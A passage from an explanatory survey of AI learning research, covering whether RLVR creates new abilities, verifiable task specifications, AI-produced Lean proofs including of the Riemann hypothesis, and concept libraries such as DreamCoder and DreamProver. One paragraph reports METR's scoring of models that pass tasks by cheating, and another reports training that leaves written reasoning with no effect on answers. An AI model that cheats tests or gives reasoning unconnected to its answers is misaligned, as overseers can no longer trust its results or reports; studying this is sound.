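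This probably explains much of the disagreement about composition. Models that occasionally produce a combination by chance can learn to use it reliably, while models that never produce it don't improve. Testing skills one at a time therefore can't predict the outcome, and can even miss a skill. Some copies that had only seen G inside combinations failed almost every question about G alone, yet used it correctly in some of their complete solutions.

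If so, training on combinations of skills should help more than training on single skills. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this. It reports that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that training on the separate skills may not be enough for the combined tasks. Wang and colleagues' models did learn from single steps, but they may already have been able to chain steps.

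### Models with a known past

Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that a model trained with RLVR for long enough can solve some problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Yue and colleagues had left open whether more training would have this effect. But when a large language model shows a new behaviour, it is hard to tell whether the base model lacked it, had it at a very low probability, or had copied it from text that nobody checked. In 2026, two groups avoided this problem by pretraining their own models.

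Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trained a model with 1 billion weights on 50 billion tokens and applied RLVR to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RLVR raised pass@1 on the GSM8K mathematics test from about 2% to about 18%, excluding some runs that failed to improve. Pass@32 rose as well. But when the model first learned from worked solutions to the same questions, RLVR raised pass@1 further and slightly lowered pass@32, the pattern Yue and colleagues had found.

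Bansal and colleagues conclude that the worked solutions cause the narrowing, and that reinforcement learning by itself widens what a model can solve. This doesn't quite fit the earlier results, since Yue and colleagues had also applied RLVR directly to base models in mathematics. The pretraining data for Yue and colleagues' base models may already have included many worked solutions. 32 attempts may also be too few to show the base model catching up.

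Direct RLVR did less well on harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining text substantially increased the benefit of RLVR, but making the model four times larger did not. So even in the study most favourable to reinforcement learning, the results depended a lot on what the model had learned in pretraining.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) went further by using an artificial language in which they could check every step. Its rules replace a group of letters with a single letter. For example, if ae becomes c and bc becomes a, then bae becomes bc and then a. Pretraining showed the model only one rule at a time, applied forwards or backwards. During RLVR, the model had to reduce a long string to a given letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward if its steps were in the right format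 and it ended on that letter.

The harder problems were too long to solve in that space by applying one rule at a time. On the 32 hardest, the base model never succeeded in 1,024 attempts per problem, which suggests an average success rate below about 1 in 10,000. After RLVR, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that merge several rules into one step, such as turning bae directly into a. At first it mostly got better at single rules. It found the shortcuts later, and by the end of training it was mostly reusing them.

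The verifier didn't check whether the steps were valid, so invalid shortcuts could also earn rewards. Abdulsalam and colleagues compared RLVR with a simpler method that throws away the wrong answers and trains the model to copy the right ones. This method also produced shortcuts, but most were invalid. GRPO produced fewer invalid ones because it also learns from wrong answers. Suppose, in the example with eight answers, that an invalid step appears in one of the two right answers and in four of the six wrong ones. The pushes add up to 1.73 − 4 × 0.58, or about −0.6, so GRPO makes the step less probable, whereas copying the right answers would make it more probable.

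The model also developed far fewer shortcuts if it had seen about as many reductions in pretraining, but fewer of them one after another. So it needed to have seen short chains of reductions as well as the rules.

The researchers repeated the main test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on simplifying logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one part of a circuit at a time. On four levels of problems too long for this method, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 within 16 attempts after RLVR, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. The trained model also simplified "X or (exactly one of Y and Y)" to X in 7 of 9 circuits. The part in brackets is always false, but nobody had shown the model this shortcut, and no training problem required it.

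This is the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can build a procedure that the base model practically never used. It is weaker evidence of new abilities, because the length limit made the problems hard. With a higher limit, the base model might have solved many of them one rule at a time.

### How rare does an answer have to be?

Researchers can interpret the same results differently because they disagree about what counts as a new ability. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with 1 billion weights through its training on GSM8K. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. By Bansal and colleagues' definition, a rise at large k means that training has expanded what the model can do. Bangera and Gupta argue that the base model already had the knowledge, since it could solve nearly all the problems within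 256 attempts. They also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal state, and these worked about equally well throughout training. They would count an ability as new only if the way the model represents problems had changed.

Much of the dispute is therefore about what counts as a "new" ability. In these experiments, the shortcuts and the longer calculations are new in the sense that the base model doesn't produce these complete solutions in a realistic number of attempts. But the model already had the rules or the single steps they are built from, so someone who requires new ingredients wouldn't call them new.

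No particular number of attempts separates the abilities a model already has from those it lacks. A language model normally gives every possible text some probability, however small, and Yue and colleagues note that even choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution. If unlimited attempts are allowed, RLVR could never create an ability, for much the same reason that Fodor thought nobody could learn a basic concept. The number of attempts that training saves is more informative. An answer with a probability of 2% takes 50 attempts on average, and one with a probability of 1 in 10,000 takes 10,000. Raising either probability to 90% is selection in the same sense, but it saves far more attempts in the second case.

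Some of the disagreement is still about facts. Researchers don't know how often RLVR widens or narrows the range of problems the largest models can solve, because the experiments that control pretraining used models with at most 4 billion weights. They also need to explain why Yuan's models learned to combine functions when those in *Select and Improve* did not. Qu's result suggests checking whether Yuan's models already occasionally combined functions before reinforcement learning.

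The number of attempts also matters in practice, because pass@256 counts a problem as solved even if 255 of the 256 answers are wrong. Someone with a verifier can pick out the right one, but without a verifier, a base model's hidden ability is of little use and RLVR has no reward signal to learn from.

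## What a task specification supplies, and what then counts as learning

Reinforcement learning with a verifier works only if somebody has specified the task well enough for a program to grade the answers. A specification can also determine which concepts the answers may use. People call a task "well-specified" for either reason, but the two kinds of specification leave a learner with different amounts to learn.

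### Two meanings of "well-specified"

Marvin Minsky, in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), called a problem well defined if it came with a systematic way to decide whether a proposed solution was acceptable. *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), which Minsky co-wrote and which gave the field its name, used the term in much the same way.

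Minsky wrote that all such problems are trivial in one sense, because a program can try every possibility until one passes the test. But he estimated that a full search of chess involves about 10¹²⁰ move choices, far too many even for a computer built from all the particles in the galaxy. He also pointed out that a test does little to guide the search. A program that can tell which of two attempts is better has no advantage over one that tries everything, unless it also knows which untried candidates resemble the better attempt. That knowledge has to come from the structure of the search space.

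Hall, in his post for the Foresight Institute, meant something else by "well-specified", namely that programmers can lay out a task's concepts in advance. A task can have either property without the other:

| | Concepts fixed in advance | Concepts not fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| **Answers can be checked** | Solving a sudoku | Proving an open conjecture |
| **Answers can't be checked in practice** | Choosing the best first move in chess | Designing a house |

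Solving a sudoku only involves placing nine digits in 81 squares. A chess player has only 20 legal first moves, but nobody can follow the game to its end to see which is best. Possible proofs of a conjecture are easier to check than to list. A computer can check every step of a finished proof, but the proof may depend on a definition that no one has thought of yet.

### How an architect gets started

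The house example comes from Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*. He listed six requirements that people had proposed for a well-structured problem, including a mechanical test for solutions, a space that can represent everything the solver might come to know about the problem, and a practicable amount of computation.

Even theorem proving isn't clearly a well-structured problem. A proof checker can test whether a proof is valid, but a mathematician may borrow an idea from the proof of a different theorem, or reason about the logical system from outside, and nobody listed those resources beforehand. Simon thought that what people call ingenuity generally involves leaving the original problem space in this way. He concluded, admitting to a slight exaggeration, that there are no well-structured problems, only ill-structured ones that somebody has formalised for a problem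 solver.

An architect's client may supply little more than a budget and a number of rooms, and the architect fills in the rest as the work proceeds. When it is time to plan the heating, the architect remembers or looks up in a handbook that the house should stay at 70 °F, that winter nights there fall to −5 °F, and that the walls lose heat at a certain rate. Choosing a heating system is then a fairly well-structured problem. Simon therefore proposed a system with two parts that take turns. One solves the current small problem, and the other notices what has become relevant, retrieves it from memory and changes the problem to take it into account.

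This explains how concepts can enter a problem without anyone listing them at the start. But Simon's architect already has the concepts or can look them up, so the account doesn't explain how to form a concept that isn't in any memory or handbook, which was Hall's difficulty.

Simon also answered the complaint that all the real thinking goes into structuring a problem. He and Allen Newell had argued that if this were true, only the first puzzle of each kind would be a problem for anybody, since people could reuse its structure for the others. Simon accepted, though, that structuring takes much of the effort.

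### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics now provides the best evidence on tasks where the answers can be checked but the concepts aren't fixed. The easier case is a question with a known final answer. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level questions of this kind from Epoch AI, an organisation that measures AI progress. The best model scored about 5% when the set came out in July 2025. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version in September 2026. It then solved the last question that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the set saturated.

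An open problem has no known answer to compare with, so a grader has to check the proof itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved in August 2026. Each problem is stated exactly in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to verify every step. The model gets this statement, a library of definitions and theorems, a proof checker and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), an offline collection of 476,000 mathematics papers. It has to prove or disprove the statement.

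With $300 and 72 hours per problem, Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more money and more attempts, and it solved three more. The computation cost over $220,000 in total, including 172 failed attempts at the remaining problems.

These scores understate how often a model can find a proof, because writing the proof in Lean can be a huge job. An OpenAI model's 18-page solution to another Erdős problem took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the library lacked a deep theorem that the solution relied on.

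The search can be simple. *Advancing mathematics research with AI-driven formal proof search* reports that its best system resolved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. A basic program that alternated between asking a language model for a proof and checking it in Lean could resolve the same problems, though it cost more on the hardest ones. Given a capable model and a reliable check, a more sophisticated search seems to have affected the cost more than the result.

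### From 722 manuscripts to the Riemann hypothesis

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

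About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the others by reading them, which takes time. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). OpenAI says the model also failed on thousands of problems, but it hasn't published those attempts, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate. Even so, the release included solutions to many of Epoch AI's 68 Erdős problems, and by 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of them.

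Two larger results followed in November. A committee of five physicists accepted OpenAI's proof that Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces, exists as a consistent mathematical object. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* says they did so by checking that the Lean version matched the problem. They wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page proof in ordinary language.

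On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and its model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the Lean proof is 17 million lines long. Independent mathematicians ran several proof checkers on it and found every step valid. They also confirmed that the formal statement matches the original conjecture, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge had steered Claude towards certain ideas over about six weeks, and he doesn't yet understand all of the proof.

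So a task doesn't need to be well-specified in Hall's sense for current systems to succeed at it. Lean lets its user define a new concept at any point, and no programmer laid out in advance what these proofs would need. It's harder to say whether the systems formed any important new concepts. The mathematician Terence Tao had said in March that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. Mathematicians now have to examine the code to find out whether this proof contains either.

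Understanding AI also raises the possibility that this ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract domains like mathematics and coding, and that the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. That would make sense if the ability depends on an automatic check, since no program can determine whether a wedding plan is good.

### Does training follow checking?

The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposes a general rule. The easier it is to check the answers to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every solvable task whose answers are easy to check. He gives five conditions:

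1. People agree on what a good answer is.
2. Checking an answer takes seconds.
3. Many answers can go through the check at once.
4. The result of the check closely follows the quality of the answer.
5. The check can rank answers, instead of only passing or failing them.

A new diet fails most of these. Anyone can suggest eating only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether people benefit.

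AlphaEvolve, a system from Google, works on problems that meet all five conditions. One was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A language model writes programs that produce arrangements, another program measures the results, and the best programs become the starting point for the next round. The system reduced the best known side length from 3.943 to 3.931. Earlier results guide later candidates, so this is a search in the full sense used here, although Wei calls it a clever form of guess and check. The system doesn't need to generalise, because a better packing is valuable even if the system learned nothing that would help with another problem.

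Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all of them are easy to check. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. If so, popular benchmarks include few tasks that are hard to check, and they provide little evidence about how AI does on such tasks.

Some tasks are easy to check but practically impossible to learn. Anyone can test a guessed key to a modern cipher by seeing whether it makes the message readable, but, as in the parity problems, a nearly correct guess looks no better than a completely wrong one. In 1961 Minsky described this kind of problem, in which small changes usually make either no difference or a very large one, so a program that tries to improve step by step wanders aimlessly.

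The cipher fails Wei's fifth condition. Wei thinks pass-or-fail checks can meet it if one averages the results over many examples, but the averages are all zero when every attempt fails. This happened with the Erdős problems that Astra attempted 172 times without success.

### Training without a verifier

Kim's *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes problems that come with their own test from those that people can check only because they already have the answer. Someone with a complete set of tests for a coding task can check a program that nobody has written before. Checking an answer to a competition question requires an answer key, so training on such questions relies on problems that people have already solved.

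Many tasks have neither, and researchers have tried to build substitutes. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues had a language model mark each answer against a list of criteria. For a medical question, the list might give five points for naming a dangerous symptom, three for asking about other medicines and two for plain language. An answer that does only the first and last would earn seven out of ten. Gunjal and colleagues report better results than with a single overall score from the same kind of judge. But the trained model is learning to earn high scores from another model, which may miss a confidently stated mistake.

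*TTRL* (Zuo et al., 2025) used the model's own most common answer to each question as the answer key. Training on that answer helps when the model is right 40% of the time and spreads its mistakes over many different answers, because the most common answer is then correct. But if a misunderstanding leads the model to the same wrong answer half the time, training reinforces the misunderstanding.

A better score after such training doesn't prove that the substitute was any good. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) rewarded a Qwen model at random, and its score on the MATH-500 test rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 when it was rewarded for correct answers. Models from other families mostly didn't improve this way. The Qwen model can't have learned any mathematics from random rewards, so training must have brought out something it could already do.

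Another approach is to turn the task into one that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) noted that specialised research proofs are hard to verify without expert review. Translating proofs into Lean largely removes that problem, but it requires those millions of lines, and nobody has a comparable language for diets or weddings.

### When the specification is wrong

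People write the checks, and they make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified tests proposed solutions to 500 real programming problems. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that models often failed. In at least 59.4% of these, or 82 problems, faulty tests rejected correct solutions. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer could score at most 83.6%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Mathematics benchmarks have errors too. Epoch AI's June 2026 correction of FrontierMath addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

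A specification can also leave out what counts as an honest solution. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR gave three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how cheating was scored, and didn't consider the figures robust. Suppose a model solves four tasks out of ten honestly, passes three by cheating and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% if researchers leave those attempts out. Whether the model reaches 50% therefore depends on how researchers score cheating, which the tests don't settle.

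Lean rules out invalid steps, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The explanation that comes with a proof can also be wrong. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues then showed that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

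Ordinary software has no single statement to confirm. Alperen Keles objects that a machine checks only the facts somebody chose to write down, and that two people are unlikely to write the same tests for the same system.

Most training checks don't assess the reasoning, and rewarding right answers can leave it with little effect on the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's written reasoning short at many points and made the model answer immediately. If its final answer is already just as probable before the reasoning begins, the reasoning had no effect on it. They trained a model with 3 billion weights on 40 kinds of puzzle. By this measure, reasoning became less important on 19 kinds, and on 18 it had almost no effect by the end of training. They also asked another model to work out the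 answer from the reasoning alone, and this became harder on 17 kinds.

On some matrix puzzles, for example, accuracy rose while the written steps shrank to a vague plan. The model probably didn't need the steps, because training it to answer directly worked about as well. When training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, the reasoning reliably became more important and more complete. Yu and colleagues could also prevent the decline by including measures of both in the reward, so the reasoning was poor mainly because training hadn't rewarded its quality. Larger models on harder problems may need their written steps more.

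### What is left to learn

In the toy world, the slots supplied nearly 7 of the 12 bits the learner needed, and the trainer's four answers supplied the rest. The first "yes" supplied 2.2 bits because only 8 of the 36 rules predicted it, and each later answer supplied one bit by halving the number of remaining rules. For a learner that allowed every labelling, each of the four answers would supply only one bit.

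A verifier provides information only after the learner proposes something, and each pass or fail then provides at most one bit on average. If one attempt in a thousand passes, the average is only about 0.011 bits per attempt. Fixed concepts therefore save the learner work before its first attempt, and a verifier makes up for their absence only if the learner can make enough attempts or good ones.

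Whether either learner in the toy world has learned depends on the definition of learning. Under the standard definition, from Mitchell's textbook *Machine Learning* (1997), a program learns from experience E, with respect to some class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E.

Before any examples, the learner that allows every labelling gets an average of 6 of the 12 objects right by guessing. After four examples, it gets those four right and an average of 4 of the other 8, so its expected score has risen to 8 and it has learned. But if P covers only the 8 objects not in the examples, its expected score is 4 both before and after, and it has learned nothing. The definition also ignores what was built in, so a program that starts with two candidate rules and needs a single example to find the correct one counts as learning,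 while a program that starts with the correct rule does not.

Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by performance, because people can buy any level of skill at a task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. His full formula has several weights and averages, but at its core each task contributes

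difficulty of generalising / (built-in knowledge + experience)

Two systems that end up equally good at a task therefore get different scores if one started closer to the solution or practised more. Chollet measures built-in knowledge as the share of the shortest program for the solution that the system's starting state already provides. Counting bits in the toy world is a rough substitute for this measure, and by that count the slots provide 57% of the answer.

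This fits the idea of general capability much better than Mitchell's definition, but it's very hard to apply. No general procedure can find the shortest program, and nobody knows how much of the solution to a given task is already in a large language model. Chollet designed his ARC-AGI puzzles to avoid this problem by relying only on basic notions such as objects and counting. Even then, a company can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows enormous skill, but by Chollet's standard we can't score it without knowing how much came from the existing literature, from Alpöge and from the computation spent on it.

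### Learning from examples in a prompt

A language model can often pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, someone could type in the trainer's four answers about circles and squares, then ask about a small blue circle. If the model replies "no", it has apparently learned the class, although its weights haven't changed.

Using examples in a prompt counts as learning by Mitchell's definition if more examples lead to better answers. Simon would have called it adaptation, his word for a brief, reversible change in how a system views a problem. He kept "learning" for changes that more or less last. By Chollet's standard, the answer depends on how much the model already knew, and critics suspect that it usually knew nearly everything it needed. Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell argued in 2021 that examples in a prompt often just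 help the model locate a task it had learned in training.

Experiments have found both. Sewon Min and colleagues (2022) replaced the labels in the examples with random ones, and accuracy on a range of classification tasks barely fell. The models can't have been working out the rule from those labels, so the examples must have helped in some other way, perhaps by showing which kind of text to expect and which answers to choose from. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) then swapped the labels, so that happy reviews counted as "negative" and unhappy ones as "positive". Small models mostly kept to the usual meanings, but large ones tended to follow the examples.

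Prompts can also convey a function that was certainly not in a network's training data. Shivam Garg and colleagues (2022) trained networks from scratch on linear functions, each of which multiplies 20 inputs by 20 random coefficients and adds the results. Given examples of a new function in the prompt, the networks predicted its values about as well as least squares does. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of such functions used in training. A network trained on only a few treated a new function as if it had to be one of those, but with enough training functions it could predict the values of functions unlike any of them.

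Locating a task and learning one therefore differ in how much information the examples must supply. Picking one of 1,024 familiar tasks takes 10 bits. Determining 20 coefficients to one part in 256 each takes 160 bits, even for a network already limited to linear functions. It would be odd to call only the second learning, because the toy learner also picked its rule from a list it had from the start.

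A better reason to doubt that the model has learned much is that it is unchanged when the conversation ends, so the next user has to supply the examples again. A person who works out a new concept today can use it tomorrow to form another one. A language model can do that only within one long prompt, unless somebody saves the result or trains the model on it.

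## Whether a system can build up its own concepts

A system that saves a concept can use it as a single step in later searches. Suppose a system writes programs from 10 symbols, and the solution to some problem is 12 symbols long. There are 10¹² candidates of that length. Now suppose the system has saved two four-symbol fragments from its solutions to easier problems, each as a new symbol, and this solution contains both. The system now has 12 symbols, and the solution is only 6 symbols long, so there are 12⁶, or about 3 million, candidates. The search is over 300,000 times smaller, although the new symbols can't express anything the old ones couldn't.

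Saving every fragment would undo this gain. If the system also saved 1,000 useless fragments, the vocabulary would have 1,012 symbols and the count would rise to about 10¹⁸, a million times more than if it had saved nothing. The two good fragments reduce the count only if the system saves fewer than 88 useless ones with them, because 88 would bring the vocabulary to 100 symbols, and 100⁶ is 10¹² again. So a system that makes its own concepts also needs a way to decide which ones to keep.

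### DreamCoder

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, described the fullest example of such a system. It typically receives 100 to 200 tasks, most of them a handful of inputs with their outputs, and repeats three phases:

1. In the waking phase, a neural network looks at each task and estimates which functions the solution is likely to use. The system tries programs in order of their estimated probability and keeps up to five that work.
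2. In the abstraction phase, the system rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms, looks for parts that they share, and saves the most useful parts in a library as new functions.
3. In the dreaming phase, it trains the network to predict solutions. Half of the training problems are tasks it has solved, and half come from random programs built out of the library. The real tasks alone would be far too few to train a network.

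New functions make solutions shorter, and the network reduces the number of functions worth trying at each place, as in Chollet's design.

DreamCoder decides what to save by compression. It tries to minimise

size of the library + total size of the rewritten solutions

A four-symbol fragment that occurs in ten solutions takes 40 symbols. If the system saves it to its library, the definition takes 4 symbols and the ten uses take one each, for a total of 14. A fragment that occurs only once takes 4 symbols if left alone and 5 if saved, so the system leaves it out of the library. These counts ignore the effect of a larger vocabulary.

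Shared parts can be hard to spot. One early solution doubled every number in a list, and another subtracted one from every number. Both do the same thing to each item, which programmers call "map". To find this shared part, the system had to consider about 10¹⁴ ways of rewriting the programs. It could cover them in minutes because it stored only one copy of each piece that different versions had in common.

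### From filtering to sorting

On list problems, DreamCoder first learned a function that picks out the items that pass a test. It used that function to build one that finds the largest number, used that one to build another that finds the nth largest, and finally sorted lists by taking the nth largest for each n in turn. With these functions, the sorting program needs only five calls, and the system found it in under ten minutes. Written in the starting language, the same program has 32 calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search would take more than 10⁷² years to find it.

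On 108 text-editing problems from a competition, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% after practising on 128 other tasks, with ten minutes for each problem. With the longer computing time the competition allowed, it solved 84.3%, compared with 82.4% for the best entrant. The competition supplies a different hand-made set of functions for each problem, but DreamCoder used a single library that it had learned. In drawing pictures and building block towers, it solved nearly all the test tasks. None of the alternatives solved more than 60%, including versions without abstraction or without dreaming. DreamCoder tended to solve more tasks when its library was deeper (a correlation of 0.79), but this doesn't show that depth was the cause.

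DreamCoder also learned 93% of 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It started with arithmetic and general operations on lists, built the basic operations on vectors, and then formed an inverse-square pattern that it used for both gravity and electric force. This goes well beyond BACON, which had no library, but like BACON, DreamCoder was given the right quantities for each law.

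People supplied DreamCoder's tasks, starting functions and network design, and each domain had its own library. To test how little the system could start with, Ellis and colleagues gave it some basic operations from the Lisp of 1959, a general way for functions to call themselves, and 20 introductory programming tasks. It solved all 20 after about five days on 64 processors, or nearly a year of processor time, while most domains took about a day on 20 to 100 processors. Its library included "map" and many other standard tools of modern programming. Unlike AM's CANONIZE, DreamCoder's abstraction phase can work on the results of its own earlier rounds, so it can keep adding layers to the library.

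The library grows only from tasks the system solves, so someone has to provide tasks that are easy enough to start with and varied enough to require new functions. Ellis and colleagues point out that people also invent their own tasks, and call this an important next step. They would rather build in a rich set of concepts and let the system learn from there than have it learn everything from a minimal start, which they don't think is likely to be the best route to AI.

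### Libraries for language models

A language model already has many concepts. *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) used one to propose programs, then used a fast compression program called Stitch to collect their shared parts into a library. The language model gave each part a name and a description. One useful part for editing words was "vowel". In the starting programming language, a vowel is "a or e or i or o or u", which is one of about 12 million (26⁵) combinations of that form. The language model could write it down without searching through them, so the system was adding a concept it already had to the library.

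Grand and colleagues compared versions with and without the various parts on three kinds of task. The figures are average shares of test tasks solved over three runs:

| System | Text editing | Questions about scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, with language guidance | 43.9% | 94.5% | 28.5% |
| Language model alone | 76.1% | 88.7% | 32.1% |
| Language model and symbolic search | 76.6% | 96.4% | 37.8% |
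| Language model and unnamed library | 53.2% | 85.8% | 21.0% |
| Language model and named library | 62.9% | 88.0% | 21.0% |
| LILO, with all its parts | 77.1% | 96.8% | 49.0% |

The language model did worse when it received functions with labels such as "fn_42". Descriptive names helped on two kinds of task, but the model still did no better than it did without a library. The full system clearly outperformed a language model with symbolic search only on drawing tasks, where its results varied widely between runs.

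LILO's library helped an ordinary program search much more than it helped a language model. When Grand and colleagues ran the search without the language model, the library raised the share of text-editing tasks solved from 22% to 64.3%, and of drawing tasks from 0.9% to 41.1%. The library makes programs shorter, which greatly helps a search that tries them one by one but matters less to a language model that can already write the longer version.

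Researchers raised similar doubts about LEGO-Prover, which collects lemmas (small proved results) for use in later proofs. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, but *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) reports that a version that couldn't share them between problems did about as well. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) examined 189 successful proofs by a small language model. Thirteen contained a word-for-word copy of a lemma from the library, but no lemma appeared in the proofs of two different problems. Each LEGO-Prover attempt also cost about six times as much as one with a simpler method. For the same money, the simpler method solved 35.9% of the problems and LEGO-Prover solved 17.5%. With stronger models, the two did about equally well.

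Si then helped to build a system with better results, *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which adapts DreamCoder's cycle to mathematical proofs in Lean. It starts with an empty library of lemmas and tries to prove about a hundred training theorems in one area, breaking the difficult ones into smaller statements. It then groups similar statements and has a language model write more general lemmas for each group. It keeps only the lemmas it can prove, and when the library is full, it drops the ones its proofs use least.

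On 154 new problems about inequalities, the results with GPT-5.3-Codex were:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No library | 55 |
| One round of lemma-making, without grouping | 53 |
| One round, with grouping | 76 |
| Repeated rounds, with grouping | 104 |

Without grouping, the library became so large that using it was slightly worse than having none. The language model still has to find the useful lemmas, even though it doesn't try every combination as the search in the symbol example does. The best library had only 41 lemmas, and 35 of them appeared in proofs of the new problems.

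So a language model can benefit from a library it helped make. But most of these lemmas were well-known theorems that were probably in the model's training data. The system may have done more to select useful concepts the model already had than to form new ones. *VeriBase* (2026) extends library learning to software verification, where reusable code also needs reusable theorems about what it does.

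A saved concept can also be a procedure written in ordinary language. Lei, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Reusable Agent Subroutines from Experience*, collected a language-model agent's successful runs and labelled recurring kinds of step, such as checking a suspect's alibi in a murder mystery. A kind of step that appeared at least three times could become a written subroutine. When the agent later calls a subroutine, a separate run of the language model carries it out. With DeepSeek-V3, average accuracy on five kinds of task rose from 38.8% to 67.4%. When the agent instead read the same text in its own prompt, accuracy was only 51.8%, so how a system uses a concept can matter as much as having it.

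The method depends on early success. On a trip-planning task, the original agent had succeeded only twice in training, and accuracy stayed near zero. The system also makes its library in a single pass and then leaves it fixed, so it doesn't build new subroutines out of earlier ones the way DreamCoder does with functions.

### Networks that stop learning

These libraries are text or code outside the network. A network can also form concepts in its weights, but only if it keeps training. Continued training causes catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what the network learned before, and loss of plasticity, in which the network becomes worse at learning anything new.

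In *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity by training networks on long sequences of tasks. In one sequence, each task was to tell two categories of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the 2,000th, about the same as for a network with no hidden layers. The later pairs were no harder, so the earlier training had damaged the network's ability to form useful features.

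The ReLU units described earlier show one way this can happen. If a unit's weights change so that it outputs zero for every input, small changes to those weights don't affect the error, so gradient descent leaves the unit as it is. A new network starts with many different random features that training can develop, but after many tasks it may have few left.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (*Nature*, 2024), Dohare and colleagues report the same problem in reinforcement learning. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights during ordinary training. They found that only algorithms that continually add variety in this way could keep learning indefinitely, and concluded that gradient descent alone is not enough for this.

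Continual backpropagation is a simple search for features. It generates them at random, trains them by gradient descent, and keeps or discards them according to how much the network uses them. This preserves the network's ability to learn but doesn't protect what it has already learned. A unit that recognises something rare may look unused and lose its weights shortly before it would be useful again.

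### Sutton's plan for making abstractions

Rich Sutton, who worked with Dohare on both papers, wants agents to form abstractions from their own experience throughout their lives. According to The Decoder, he sees forgetting and the loss of the ability to learn as the main problem with today's systems. His proposed design is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving until some condition is met, such as walking until reaching a door. The knowledge includes predictions of what will happen if the agent follows each option.

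Sutton's abstract for a talk at MIT CSAIL gives five steps, which a robot in a house can illustrate:

1. Create a new feature. The robot comes to distinguish open doors from closed ones.
2. Pose the subproblem of achieving that feature. The robot sets itself the task of getting a door open.
3. Learn to solve the subproblem. After some practice it has an option for opening doors.
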